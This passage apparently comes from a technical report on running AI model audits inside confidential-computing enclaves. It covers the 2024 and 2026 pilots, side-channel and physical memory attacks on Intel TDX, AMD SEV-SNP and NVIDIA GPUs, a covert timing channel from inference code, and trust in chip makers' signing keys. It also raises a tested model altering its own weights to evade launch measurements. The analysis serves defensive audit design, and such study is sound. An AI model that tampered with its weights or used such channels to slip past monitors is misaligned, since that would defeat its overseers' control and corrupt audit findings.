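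The prompts were still much safer than in an API test, where a mistake could carry them from Google's ordinary systems into training data. Google would probably have needed to plant hostile code or misuse its attestation service to extract the prompts from the enclave. The pilot therefore seems to give good protection against accidental contamination, which was one of its stated aims, but weaker protection against a developer determined to cheat.

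### What the pilot reported

The publications don't report how Gemini performed. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical paper for the findings, but it gives no scores, number of prompts or running times. The paper's diagram of the method shows only aggregate scores going to the evaluator, but in the experiment AVERI's staff decrypted the model's replies and graded them. They therefore saw more than aggregate scores, but no more than they would have seen through an API.

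The paper puts the enclave's overhead at less than 5%. That figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, published before confidential mode was generally available, and the paper reports no measurement from the pilot. The account of the 2024 trial also cites a figure below 5% without measuring it. Wang, Waqas and Smith measured losses of 15% and 17% on the same combination of H100, Intel TDX and Google Cloud. A slowdown of that size would hardly matter for a benchmark that runs once.

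Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test advanced models on cyberattacks. They write that if such a model changed its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. Launch measurements would not detect such a change, because they stay the same when a program already in memory changes. The parties would need a separate monitor that kept checking the running software, and they would have to protect it from the model.

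### How far each trial is from an open-ended audit

| | 2024 trial | *Attestable Audits* | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size not published |
| Tests | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | Reserve and private prompts, number not published |
| Real secrets | None | None | Google's weights and code; the prompts of MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
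| Hardware | H100 with AMD SEV-SNP | Four processor cores, no GPU | One H100 with Intel TDX |
| White-box tests | None, though the architecture was visible | None | None |
| Investigating agent | None | None | None |
| Speed loss measured | No | Yes | No |
| Independent attempt to break in | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The 2024 trial tested a way for two organisations to agree on a computation. An audit of a flagship model would involve a model roughly 700 times larger than the trial's, if the flagship has the 1.05 trillion parameters assumed earlier for a frontier model. The flagship would also have a hidden architecture and valuable secrets to protect.

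*Attestable Audits* is about as far from practical use, because even an 8-billion-parameter model ran at under two tokens a second. Its public log and signed answers could be useful in a larger system, but the researchers have not yet moved them to a GPU.

The 2026 pilot is the closest of the three, but its subject model, Flash-Lite, was far from a flagship. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5*, the family's models of Flash size and below are trained with distillation, in which they learn to imitate a larger model. If all of Flash-Lite's weights were in the H100's memory at one byte each, it has at most 80 billion parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the assumed flagship. Google's willingness to put this model in an enclave is therefore weak evidence that a developer would do the same with its most valuable model, especially on another company's machines. Trask and colleagues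 name clusters of many H100s or B200s as their next step. Pour Demain has since run a much larger model on eight GPUs and read its activations, though without an investigating agent.

The tests were also much more limited than an investigation. MLCommons acknowledges in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that AILuminate uses artificial single prompts and does not test sustained interactions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one message might agree to it after 20 messages, and an investigating agent would try that. A good grade also indicates only that a model seems at least as safe as a reference group of available models.

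Larger hardware would not close this gap, because the seven steps require both parties to approve all the code before the enclave runs it. None of the three trials tested the alternative that an agent needs, in which the parties approve a sandbox and an output limit instead of each program.

None of them reports an attack by outsiders either. The next pilot could let an independent security team control the host and try to recover marked prompts and dummy weights. A second team could write hostile inference code that tries to leak the prompts from inside. AVERI could then rely on a test rather than on trust in Google when it accepts code that it cannot inspect.

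## Known attacks and side channels

No published attack appears to have read a model's weights directly out of a GPU in confidential mode. But the GPU takes its instructions from the confidential virtual machine on the processor, and researchers have broken both technologies that protected that machine in these trials, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on security flaws in AMD's version and four on Intel's.

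An attacker who can only watch the network learns little, but one who owns the machine and opens it can defeat the whole design.

### Watching the network

Encryption hides a message's content but not its length or timing. AES-GCM, for example, produces one byte of ciphertext for each byte of plaintext, plus a fixed-size tag. If a server sends each token of a reply as a separate message, an observer can subtract the tag and work out each token's length. The sentence "The invoice total is wrong" might appear as 3, 8, 6, 3 and 6 characters, counting the spaces. Many sentences fit that pattern, but far fewer replies fit a pattern of 500 lengths, especially if the observer can already guess the topic. The pause before the first token also grows with the length of the prompt.

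Leaks through the size and timing of network traffic threaten the tests more than the weights. They matter most when the agent and the subject model run on different servers, because the host operator can watch the connection between them. A passive observer leaves no trace, so the parties have to prevent the leak in advance. An agent usually waits for the whole reply anyway, so the server can send it in one piece, padded to a fixed size, at a fixed time. A 500-token reply in English takes up about two kilobytes, and padding it to eight kilobytes would add almost no traffic.

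### What the host can learn from the processor

The hypervisor decides when a confidential virtual machine runs and which physical memory it gets. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that memory encryption leaves access patterns visible. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers exploited such patterns in SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting a single program. They used the operating system to track which memory pages the program requested, and from this they inferred what the program was doing. According to the survey, nobody has systematically studied how language models leak information this way inside enclaves.

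*SparSEEty* (2026) describes an attack that extracts tokens from serving systems that use sparsity, skipping parts of the model that matter little for the current token. In principle, the parts such a system fetches depend on the text, so its memory accesses can reveal the text. A mixture-of-experts model could have the same problem if the server keeps some experts in main memory and fetches them when needed. Keeping every expert in GPU memory should hide from the host which experts the model uses.

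Attackers can also read the processor's performance counters. These record events such as failed cache lookups, and their values can depend on secret data. Gu and colleagues cite CounterSEVeillance, which used these counters against AMD SEV-SNP, and TELESCOPE, which used a neighbouring core's counters against Intel TDX. In single-stepping, the host interrupts the virtual machine after each instruction so that it can match every observation to one instruction. This slows the program down, but software inside the virtual machine could not easily distinguish an attack from a busy machine.

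The encrypted data can itself leak information. The processor encrypts each block of main memory with a key K and the block's physical address a:

C = E_K(a, P)

The encryption is deterministic, unlike AES-GCM with a new IV for each message, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can see the ciphertext can tell when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) cites two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used this weakness on AMD's technology to leak neural networks' weights and users' inputs.

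AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, which should stop software from reading it. On processors without this feature, a model running on the GPU is partly protected because its weights stay in GPU memory after loading, but the prompts, replies and encryption keys still pass through main memory. A ciphertext attack during an audit would therefore threaten the evaluator's tests for longer than the developer's weights.

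Some software attacks can also change what the virtual machine does. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) manipulates the stack pointer, which holds the address of a program's temporary data. CacheWarp, another attack on AMD machines, makes part of a virtual machine's memory revert to an earlier state. An attacker could perhaps use such a method to skip a check in the output gate or change a score. Firmware or microcode updates fix most of these flaws (microcode is the low-level code inside the processor), so the key services should refuse machines with old versions.

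### What the host can learn from the GPU

Most of the direct evidence on GPUs in confidential mode comes from Gu and colleagues' tests of an H100. In those tests, the host could read command headers and estimate the size of some transfers from their timing. They also found that the commands for erasing freed memory are signed but not encrypted, so the host can read them and tell when the driver frees memory. Serving software that reserves its GPU memory once at the start would reveal little this way.

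The size of the encrypted data in the staging buffer may reveal more. After each step, the GPU returns about four bytes of tokens per conversation to the processor. If CUDA sends them as one unpadded message, the host could count the conversations from its size and estimate the length of the replies from the number of steps. Gu and colleagues could not observe how CUDA packages this data, so this leak is unconfirmed. NVIDIA could prevent it by padding transfers to a few standard sizes. Gu and colleagues suggest random delays as another way to hide the timing of the driver's own transfers.

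Researchers have reconstructed whole neural networks by recording unencrypted traffic on the PCIe and memory connections. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks harder now that confidential mode encrypts the traffic.

Other research describes side channels between GPUs that share part of a server. *NVBleed* (2025) covers side channels on the links between NVIDIA GPUs, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) covers one through the host's memory. In both cases, one program's activity can affect another's timing. Encrypting NVLink traffic would hide its content but not necessarily its volume. Someone running a model on one group of GPUs may therefore still learn something about the activity of a model on another group in the same server. Neither paper is evidence that an attacker can read data from a GPU in confidential mode.

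### Fabricked and other firmware attacks

Fabricked, an attack from researchers at ETH Zurich, requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI firmware that starts the server, but no physical access. AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should withstand an attacker who controls them.

SEV-SNP relies on a table in main memory that records which virtual machine owns each page. When the server starts, AMD's security processor is supposed to fill in this table and block the hypervisor from changing it. The security processor's writes to memory pass through the Infinity Fabric, which connects the parts of the CPU. Schlüter and colleagues found that malicious boot firmware could leave some of the fabric's routing settings unlocked. The hypervisor could then divert the security processor's writes, so the table kept whatever the attacker had put there. The security processor still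 reported a successful start.

An attacker who controls the table can alter the security processor's records about a virtual machine. The first demonstration switched on debug mode after the virtual machine had passed attestation. The record is encrypted, but changing the ciphertext scrambles the contents, which gives a 50% chance of setting the debug bit. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The host could then read and write all of the virtual machine's memory. Checking the debug flag before releasing a key does not prevent this, because the attacker changes the flag afterwards.

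In the second demonstration, the researchers started a modified virtual machine and replaced its measurement with the approved machine's measurement. The security processor signed the false report every time. The owner of the virtual machine could not detect either attack.

Neither demonstration involved a GPU, but reading the virtual machine's memory would expose the tests, the weights as they load and the keys for communicating with the GPU. An attacker who can also write to that memory could make the driver copy the weights back out of the GPU. The GPU's protection would still be working, but the GPU would be running commands from a virtual machine that the attacker controls.

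Schlüter and colleagues tested the attack on a Zen 5 server. They had no suitable motherboards for Zen 3 or Zen 4 and did not try the attack on a cloud service. They could not examine Intel's equivalent checks because Intel does not document them, though an earlier review of TDX by Google's Project Zero found no weakness of this kind. As a fix, they propose that the security processor confirm that the routing settings are locked and then rebuild its map of memory. The hardware also gives priority to the wrong routing rules, and the researchers don't know whether fixing that would require a new processor.

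The researchers informed AMD of the flaw in August 2025. AMD acknowledged it, told them it could mitigate the flaw, and planned to list it as CVE-2025-54510. Tom's Hardware dates the public disclosure to April 2026. The researchers point out that cloud companies have to learn of such flaws before their customers so that they can install the fix, even though the cloud company may be the attacker. This is awkward for an audit hosted by a developer with a cloud business, because the developer could learn of a flaw months before the evaluator.

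Other attacks target the same security processor. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows that the hypervisor can change the address mapping of the processor's internal devices and make the security processor write values the attacker chooses.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a more lasting problem in AMD's older Milan servers. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor and extracted the secret seed behind the chip's attestation keys, using only software. The seed is fixed in the chip, so new firmware does not change it. Someone who already has the seed could presumably sign reports claiming that the machine is fully updated. Requiring a minimum firmware version is therefore a weak safeguard on Milan, and an audit should probably avoid these processors.

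### Altering weights through data-centre components

In 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could change a model's answers by altering its weights in a running server. According to Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, one model greatly raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In another case, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attacker needed network access either to the server's management chip (the baseboard management controller) or to a data processing unit (DPU), a separate computer that helps run a data centre, and certain security settings had to be off. The change took less than a minute, and the user could not detect it.

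An attacker could use this method to make a subject model seem safer or more dangerous than it is during an audit. CNN's report does not mention confidential mode, but an enclave should stop the attack wherever the weights are stored. The enclave can detect altered weights on disk or in the staging buffer, and it blocks outside access to weights in main memory and on the GPU.

One of the independent experts CNN consulted compared Eclypsium's attack to other direct memory access attacks, in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the processor's software. Confidential computing is designed to stop such attacks. NVIDIA called the scenarios hypothetical and said that they were not new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block them. Confidential mode therefore seems likely to stop Eclypsium's attack, but a published test would be better evidence than this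 reasoning.

The management controller remains a concern because on many servers it can install boot firmware, a step Fabricked requires. NVIDIA's security team found 18 flaws in one management firmware package commonly used in data centres. An outsider who broke into the controller through such a flaw might gain the same powers as a dishonest host operator. The parties should keep the controllers on a separate network and stop anyone from installing firmware during the audit.

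### Reading the memory modules

A server's main memory modules plug into slots on the motherboard. An attacker with physical access can insert an interposer, a small board between a module and its slot that records or changes the signals. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues used this kind of access to read the unencrypted memory addresses and follow a protected program's access patterns. Such equipment was thought to cost about $170,000, but three attacks disclosed in 2025 cost much less.

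| Attack | Hardware | What the interposer does | What the attacker gains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Records ciphertext | Attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory | Read and write access to SGX memory; compromise of SEV-SNP machines | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Records ciphertext | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

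All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption. WireTap's researchers built a dictionary that matches pieces of ciphertext to known data. The attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, the researchers explain in The Hacker News (2025).

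Battering RAM follows a 2024 attack by the same researchers, BadRAM, which also made two addresses refer to the same memory. The chip makers responded to BadRAM with software fixes, including a check for such duplicates when the server starts. Battering RAM's interposer creates the duplicate only after that check has finished. KU Leuven, where the project was based, says this shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

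Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the recording method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They extracted the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys while the processor was signing a single quote. Signatures of the common ECDSA type show why one can be enough. The signer chooses a secret random number k, and the signature's two parts, r and s, satisfy

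s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here h is the hash of the message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Anyone who learns k can solve for the key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

The signing program uses successive pieces of k to look up values in a table. It avoids timing differences, but the table entries still pass through memory as recognisable ciphertext. The researchers matched each lookup with an entry and so recovered k piece by piece.

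Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on an AMD Zen 5 machine. The processor was hiding its ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a device on the memory bus could still read it. The same method could presumably expose an enclave's TLS key, which would make relay attacks possible even against the stronger forms of attested TLS.

### How a stolen processor key defeats an intact GPU

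TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a report from a genuine GPU in another computer, while the attackers' programs ran without any protection. The attack did not steal any keys from an NVIDIA GPU. Its target was dstack, enclave software from Phala, which employs Yin and Wang.

An attack on an audit could follow the same pattern. The attacker runs the approved software in ordinary memory, where every value is readable, and signs a quote that falsely places the software in a confidential virtual machine. The attacker also obtains a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere. Because the signatures are valid and the measurements are approved, the developer's key service releases the key to the weights, and the evaluator's service releases the tests.

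Putting a genuine confidential GPU in the attacker's machine would not solve this problem. The NVIDIA driver agrees on session keys with the GPU, and because the driver would be running in ordinary memory, the attacker could read the keys and decrypt the traffic even if the GPU encrypted it correctly. Trusted I/O would not help either, since the evidence that the processor had admitted the GPU would be part of the forged quote.

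Neither party could detect this from the attestation. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate only after someone discovers the theft.

### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD do not regard these physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but treats such attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar answer on Battering RAM.

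SecurityWeek reports that Intel recommended a memory encryption feature in some Xeon processors as additional protection against Battering RAM and urged customers to protect their machines physically. The researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates cannot fix the flaw. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also said it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode.

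Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted attacks of this kind because its encryption varied with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that this variation was dropped in server processors to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix as of 2026.

NVIDIA's threat model covers a recording device placed between the processor and the GPU, but Intel's and AMD's exclude one placed between the processor and its memory. An enclave needs both chips, so the whole machine doesn't withstand simple physical tampering, though a customer who reads only NVIDIA's documents could conclude that it does.

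The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud company that secures its buildings with guards and cameras and has no stake in the audit. It is a serious gap when the developer hosts the audit, because the developer can open its own servers at any time. Chuang and colleagues make a similar criticism of blockchain networks that admit anyone's machine based on its attestation.

They report that some of these networks now verify a machine's location or accept only listed processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) likewise proposes assurance that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data centre. A list of approved processors would keep out forged quotes from other machines and help against diversion attacks, but it would not protect a listed machine from its owner. Chuang and colleagues also extracted an application's private key without using the stolen attestation key, so the owner could attack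 the audit even if every attestation were genuine.

An evaluator who has to use the developer's hardware should inspect the memory slots, seal the server and keep it under observation until the audit ends. This should catch an interposer, because someone has to open the machine to fit one, but it cannot show whether someone extracted a key earlier and then removed the interposer. New processors delivered directly to the evaluator would reduce that risk, though using an independent host would be simpler.

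### When both parties' code shares an enclave

Most of these attacks come from outside the enclave. In an audit, however, the developer's inference code and the evaluator's agent may share one confidential virtual machine, and memory encryption does not separate them. Either may leak information to the other through shared processor caches, memory use and the timing of GPU work.

Sharing a GPU is particularly risky. Gu and colleagues cite attacks that use GPU caches, inject code into other programs or exploit flaws in how a GPU is partitioned. These attacks usually require the attacker and victim to share direct access to the GPU, so confidential mode's outer boundary does not protect against them. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes how researchers reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% by flipping bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, an ordinary GPU. The parties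 would notice if a model broke down, but a smaller change could distort the findings unnoticed. The agent's code should therefore never run on the subject model's GPUs.

Even a completely separate agent can learn something from the speed of replies. An H200 takes about 1.7 milliseconds to read 8 GB of weights. If a model running on eight H200s produces a token every 5 milliseconds, it can read at most about

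8 GPUs × 8 GB × (5 ÷ 1.7) ≈ 190 GB

per token. At one byte per parameter, the agent would know that the model uses no more than about 190 billion parameters for each token. A developer may want to keep this secret. The interface could return replies only at fixed times, and the output cap would limit what the agent could report.

The evaluator's tests are harder to protect, because the inference code has to read every test in plaintext. In an ordinary side-channel attack, the program with the secret leaks it by accident. In an audit, a program inside the enclave could also deliberately signal to someone outside through a covert channel. If the developer runs the machine, it could control both the sender and the receiver.

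Suppose the inference code takes 5 milliseconds per decoding step and adds one millisecond to a step to send a 1. The host can see the timing because each step's tokens pass through the staging buffer. At nearly 200 steps a second, this could transmit up to about 200 bits (25 bytes) per second. The average delay would be 10%, well within the published range for confidential mode's overhead.

| Secret | Size | Time to send at 25 bytes a second |
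|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | About 1.3 seconds |
| Test prompt | 500 bytes | 20 seconds |
| Thousand test prompts | 500 kilobytes | About 5.6 hours |
| Weights | 1 terabyte | Over 1,200 years |

These figures are calculated for an assumed program, and noise would lower the rate in practice. But even one bit per second would leak about 20 prompts a day. The output gate would not detect the leak, because the signal leaves through the machine's timing. Padding inside the inference code would not help if that code is sending the signal.

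The evaluator can reduce the risk by hiring an independent host that gives the developer no timing, power or traffic data. If the developer must host the audit, reviewing all of its inference code becomes much more important, and AVERI could not do that in Google's pilot. The evaluator can also mix decoy prompts with the real ones, which makes a leaked set less useful. Separate virtual machines would protect the agent's unused tests and private reasoning, but not the prompts the subject model must answer.

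A dishonest evaluator would gain much less from such a channel. Its code would need a cooperating host, and sending a large model's weights would take too long to be useful. However, the code could send a decryption key in seconds, which is another reason to erase that key once the weights have loaded.

### Consequences for an audit

The table applies the published results and the calculations above to an audit. "Possible" means the consequence seems to follow from the weakness, but nobody appears to have shown it in an audit with a confidential GPU.

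| Attack | Access needed | Evidence from | Exposes weights | Exposes tests | Falsifies results | Could the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and timing of streamed replies | Network | Reasoning from the encryption method | No | In part | No | No |
| Access patterns, counters and single-stepping | Host software | Processors | Possible during loading | Possible | No | Perhaps as a slowdown |
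| Ciphertext patterns | Host software | AMD processors | Shown for neural networks; possible during loading to a GPU | Possible | No | Unlikely |
| StackWarp and CacheWarp | Host software | AMD processors | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Visible GPU commands and transfers | Host software | Confidential H100 | No | Only patterns of activity | Possible by reordering commands | Unlikely |
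| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | AMD Zen 5 | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Theft of the attestation seed | Software control of the host | AMD Milan | Possible with a forged report | Possible with a forged report | Possible | No |
| Eclypsium's alteration of weights | DPU or management controller | NVIDIA platform, confidential mode not mentioned | Confidential mode should prevent it | Confidential mode should prevent it | Confidential mode should prevent it | Not in the demonstration |
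| WireTap | Physical | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Possible if the audit relies on SGX | Possible if the audit relies on SGX | Possible if the audit relies on SGX | Only by inspection |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Only by inspection |
| TEE.fail | Physical | Intel and AMD, DDR5; bypassed NVIDIA attestation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Only by inspection, and not after someone has removed the device |
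| GPU cache and bit-flip attacks | Code on the same GPU | Ordinary GPUs | Possible | Possible | Possible | Only if the model visibly fails |
| Covert channel from inference code | Code in the enclave and a cooperating host | Calculation | No | Possible | No | Perhaps as a slowdown |

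## Who must trust the chip makers, and for what

An audit depends on signatures that trace back to Intel or AMD for the processor and to NVIDIA for the GPU, even when the building is guarded and the machines have no known flaws. How much each party risks depends on what it brings to the audit and what it already trusts the chip makers with.

### What each party relies on

The developer relies on the chip makers not to expose its weights. A chip maker could expose them by certifying a false enclave, which would receive the decryption key, or by building a leak into its chips or firmware. Most developers already take the second risk, because they run their models on GPUs they cannot inspect. NVIDIA (2025) announced that OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems and that Anthropic would start with one gigawatt. But in an audit on someone else's premises, the developer's own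 guards and networks don't protect the machine, so a false certification could lead the developer to send the key to a thief.

The evaluator relies on the chip makers to keep its tests secret and to certify only genuine enclaves. If the tests leak, the evaluator loses a benchmark and may have to write a new one. If a chip maker certifies a fake enclave, the evaluator may be testing a different model, or software may be altering the replies. The evaluator would then publish a wrong finding under its own name.

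A government that relies on the finding also takes on this second risk, though it usually never connects to the enclave. It could ask for the saved attestation and check the signatures itself, but a forged attestation would pass this check as it passed the evaluator's. Only other evidence, such as a visit to the data centre by the government's own inspector, would help. In the 2026 pilot, Singapore's institute tested an American developer's model on that developer's cloud, using processors and GPUs from two other American companies.

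No chip maker checks another's chips. Intel's Trust Authority service verifies the processor's evidence but sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service. A failure at either company is enough to break the enclave, because a forged report for either chip can expose the weights.

### What a signing key allows

Gloria Z wrote the 2026 analysis of enclaves for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of the dangers of superintelligent AI. In it, Z calls the origin of the chips' keys the hardest part of the hardware to accept. Anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports of any measurements without having the chip.

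Suppose a thief has the key a chip maker uses to certify its processors. The thief creates a key pair on a laptop and signs a certificate for a processor that does not exist. When the developer sends its nonce, the thief writes a quote containing the nonce, the approved measurements, the latest patch level, a debug flag set to off and the thief's own public key. All the signatures are valid, so the developer's key service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the thief's public key. The thief also needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a place on the network from which to answer instead of the real enclave, both of which a dishonest host operator would have.

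Other keys allow other kinds of fraud.

| Key | What misuse allows | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key of one chip | False reports in that chip's name | A list of approved chips, unless this chip is on it; revoking one certificate |
| Chip maker's certification key | False reports from any number of invented chips | A list of approved chips that the parties recorded themselves; revocation, which also invalidates honest chips' certificates |
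| Chip maker's firmware signing key | Altered firmware that a genuine chip accepts | Comparing hashes, if the code that does the measuring is sound |
| Signing key of an online verification service | False verdicts on any machine | Checking the original evidence locally |

The firmware key may be the most dangerous key for an audit that uses a list of approved processors, because a false report made possible by that key would come from a processor on the list, in the right building.

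ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the chip maker in the same class of attackers as its suppliers, such as the factory that makes the chips, because any of them might copy the private keys stored in the hardware. The class also includes anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier. Confidential computing offers no protection against these attackers because it assumes that the maker's hardware and firmware are uncompromised. Fraud may also be possible without a stolen key if the cryptography is weak, and ANSSI cites a past flaw in how AMD processors verified microcode signatures as an example of such weakness.

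Foreign intelligence services have an obvious reason to be interested in companies that hold such keys. In November 2026 NVIDIA's board opened an independent investigation into reports that foreign intelligence had targeted its then chief executive, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and China's foreign ministry denies them. UA.News' *A Chinese Spy, Jensen Huang, and Falling Stock Prices* (2026) reports that NVIDIA saw no reason to believe anyone had compromised its trade secrets. Neither account mentions signing keys.

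A chip maker can make theft harder by dividing a signing key among several people. If signing requires any three of five holders, a thief has to corrupt three of them. If the thief has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each holder, the chance of success falls from 10% with a single holder to about 0.9%. Dividing the key helps much less against a government order, because a company can instruct all five of its employees to comply. To guard against that, the holders would have to work for different organisations, preferably in different countries. Before an audit, the parties should ask each chip maker who can use its certification keys, how many people have to agree, and whether the maker records each use.

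### Firmware that outsiders cannot rebuild

The parties cannot rebuild the processor's microcode or the GPU's closed firmware, because the source code isn't public. Matching hashes show that the GPU is running files NVIDIA released, but the evaluator must trust NVIDIA about what those files do.

Publishing the source code would solve only part of the problem. The first code a chip runs is in read-only memory built into the silicon, and every later measurement depends on it. If that code or the circuit around it were malicious, it could record the approved hash no matter what the chip then loaded. To rule this out, someone would have to compare the physical chip with its design. This usually destroys the chip, and other chips from the same factory could still be different.

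Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust the chip maker for these lowest layers, but argue that two things limit the danger. The firmware's security version is bound into the key that signs the report, so the report cannot show a newer version than the one the machine runs. The firmware is also the same for every user of the hardware, so a host operator cannot use it to target one victim.

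Both are good arguments against a dishonest host operator, but neither applies to the chip maker. The maker assigns the version numbers, so it could sign altered firmware for one customer's machine under the same number as the public release. If that firmware also controlled its own measurement, comparing hashes would not expose it.

The parties also cannot rely on an official certificate. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which approved laboratories test products against published security requirements. ANSSI wrote in October 2025 that none of the main confidential computing platforms had gone through such an evaluation, and that no set of requirements for secure remote execution existed. Anyone trusting the hardware therefore had to rely on the makers' own documents and on the researchers who look for flaws in it.

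### When nobody needs to collude

Trask and colleagues say that the host operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. ANSSI makes the same assumption in what it calls a simplified account. The claim is reasonable if the operator controls only the software and the processor has no unpatched flaws.

Confidential computing's protection fails once the operator opens the server. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but TEE.fail recovered signing keys by recording encrypted memory traffic, without any help from a chip maker. An operator could also buy a signing key that someone had stolen from the chip maker, which would not require the chip maker's cooperation either.

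A chip maker acting alone has a harder task because it needs a way to get the data out. It could release microcode that makes the processor's random numbers predictable, and the parties might install it themselves as a security update. Software that took all its randomness from the processor would then generate encryption keys that the chip maker could guess, and anyone who had recorded the network traffic could decrypt it without the host operator's knowledge.

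A government could also order both companies to cooperate. The result would be the same as if they had colluded, even if both objected.

In the 2026 pilot, Google developed the model, operated the host and verified the attestation, so it could in principle have issued a false verdict without help from Intel or NVIDIA. If the evaluator had checked the chips' original evidence itself, Google would have needed a forged signature or a physical attack on its own servers to deceive it, and the evaluator would still have had to trust Google not to open those servers.

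The roles overlap further when the developer also designs the accelerator. Google designs the TPU, an AI chip that competes with NVIDIA's GPUs, and Gloria Z notes that published designs for private AI services already mention TPU enclaves. If Google ran an audit of Gemini on TPUs in its own cloud, it would be developer, host operator and chip maker. It could then do alone what would otherwise require collusion between host and chip maker. Intel or AMD might still vouch for the processor, but Google could obtain the tests anyway by issuing a false TPU report. An evaluator should insist on another company's accelerators or on full control of the machines.

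### Parties under contract

For an ordinary commercial audit, a chip maker that both sides rely on is still easier to trust than the opposing party. The developer would benefit directly from seeing the tests, while NVIDIA has little use for them. If the tests run in an enclave on an independent host's hardware, the developer could read them only by breaking the enclave or persuading a chip maker to commit fraud. That fraud might require several employees, and someone could later discover the false certificate or altered firmware file.

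The chip maker would also risk its business with everyone else. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October. For a company that thinks only about money, honesty pays if

q × L > G

where q is the chance that someone discovers the fraud, L is what discovery would cost the company and G is what it would gain.

NVIDIA could gain something, because it has large financial interests in developers that outsiders may want to audit. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI earlier in 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Took a $30 Billion Investment From Nvidia* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has also guaranteed $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, so it would have to pay if OpenAI could not. By November 2026 its stakes in private companies, including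 Anthropic, were worth $65.5 billion, nearly three times as much as in January. NVIDIA also planned to invest another $10 billion in Anthropic alongside Anthropic's stock market listing, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic’s Giant IPO Will Tie It Closer to Nvidia* (2026).

Suppose that a damaging audit would reduce the value of a $30 billion stake by 10%, so that G is $3 billion, and that proof of fraud would cost NVIDIA 10% of a year's data-centre revenue at the current rate, or about $43 billion. Fraud would then lose NVIDIA money on average only if the chance of discovery were above 7%. Both 10% figures are invented, but the example shows how much the deterrent depends on detection, and a well-made forgery leaves little evidence. The revenue figure also overstates what NVIDIA has at stake, since most customers buy its GPUs for their speed and many would have no alternative supplier.

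NVIDIA has a financial interest in the result when the audited model belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic, and an evaluator should disclose that interest when it publishes a finding. The interest is not evidence that NVIDIA would falsify an audit. Its managers would risk prosecution and lost revenue, and a single audit may have little effect on a developer's value. A developer in which NVIDIA has no stake has a different concern, because it would be trusting its weights to a company that profits when the developer's competitors do well.

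The processor maker doesn't provide a fully independent check either. NVIDIA announced in 2025 that it would develop several generations of data-centre products jointly with Intel. A company's interest in protecting its revenue also doesn't deter an employee from taking a bribe, so the custody of the keys matters even if the company is honest.

### Rival states

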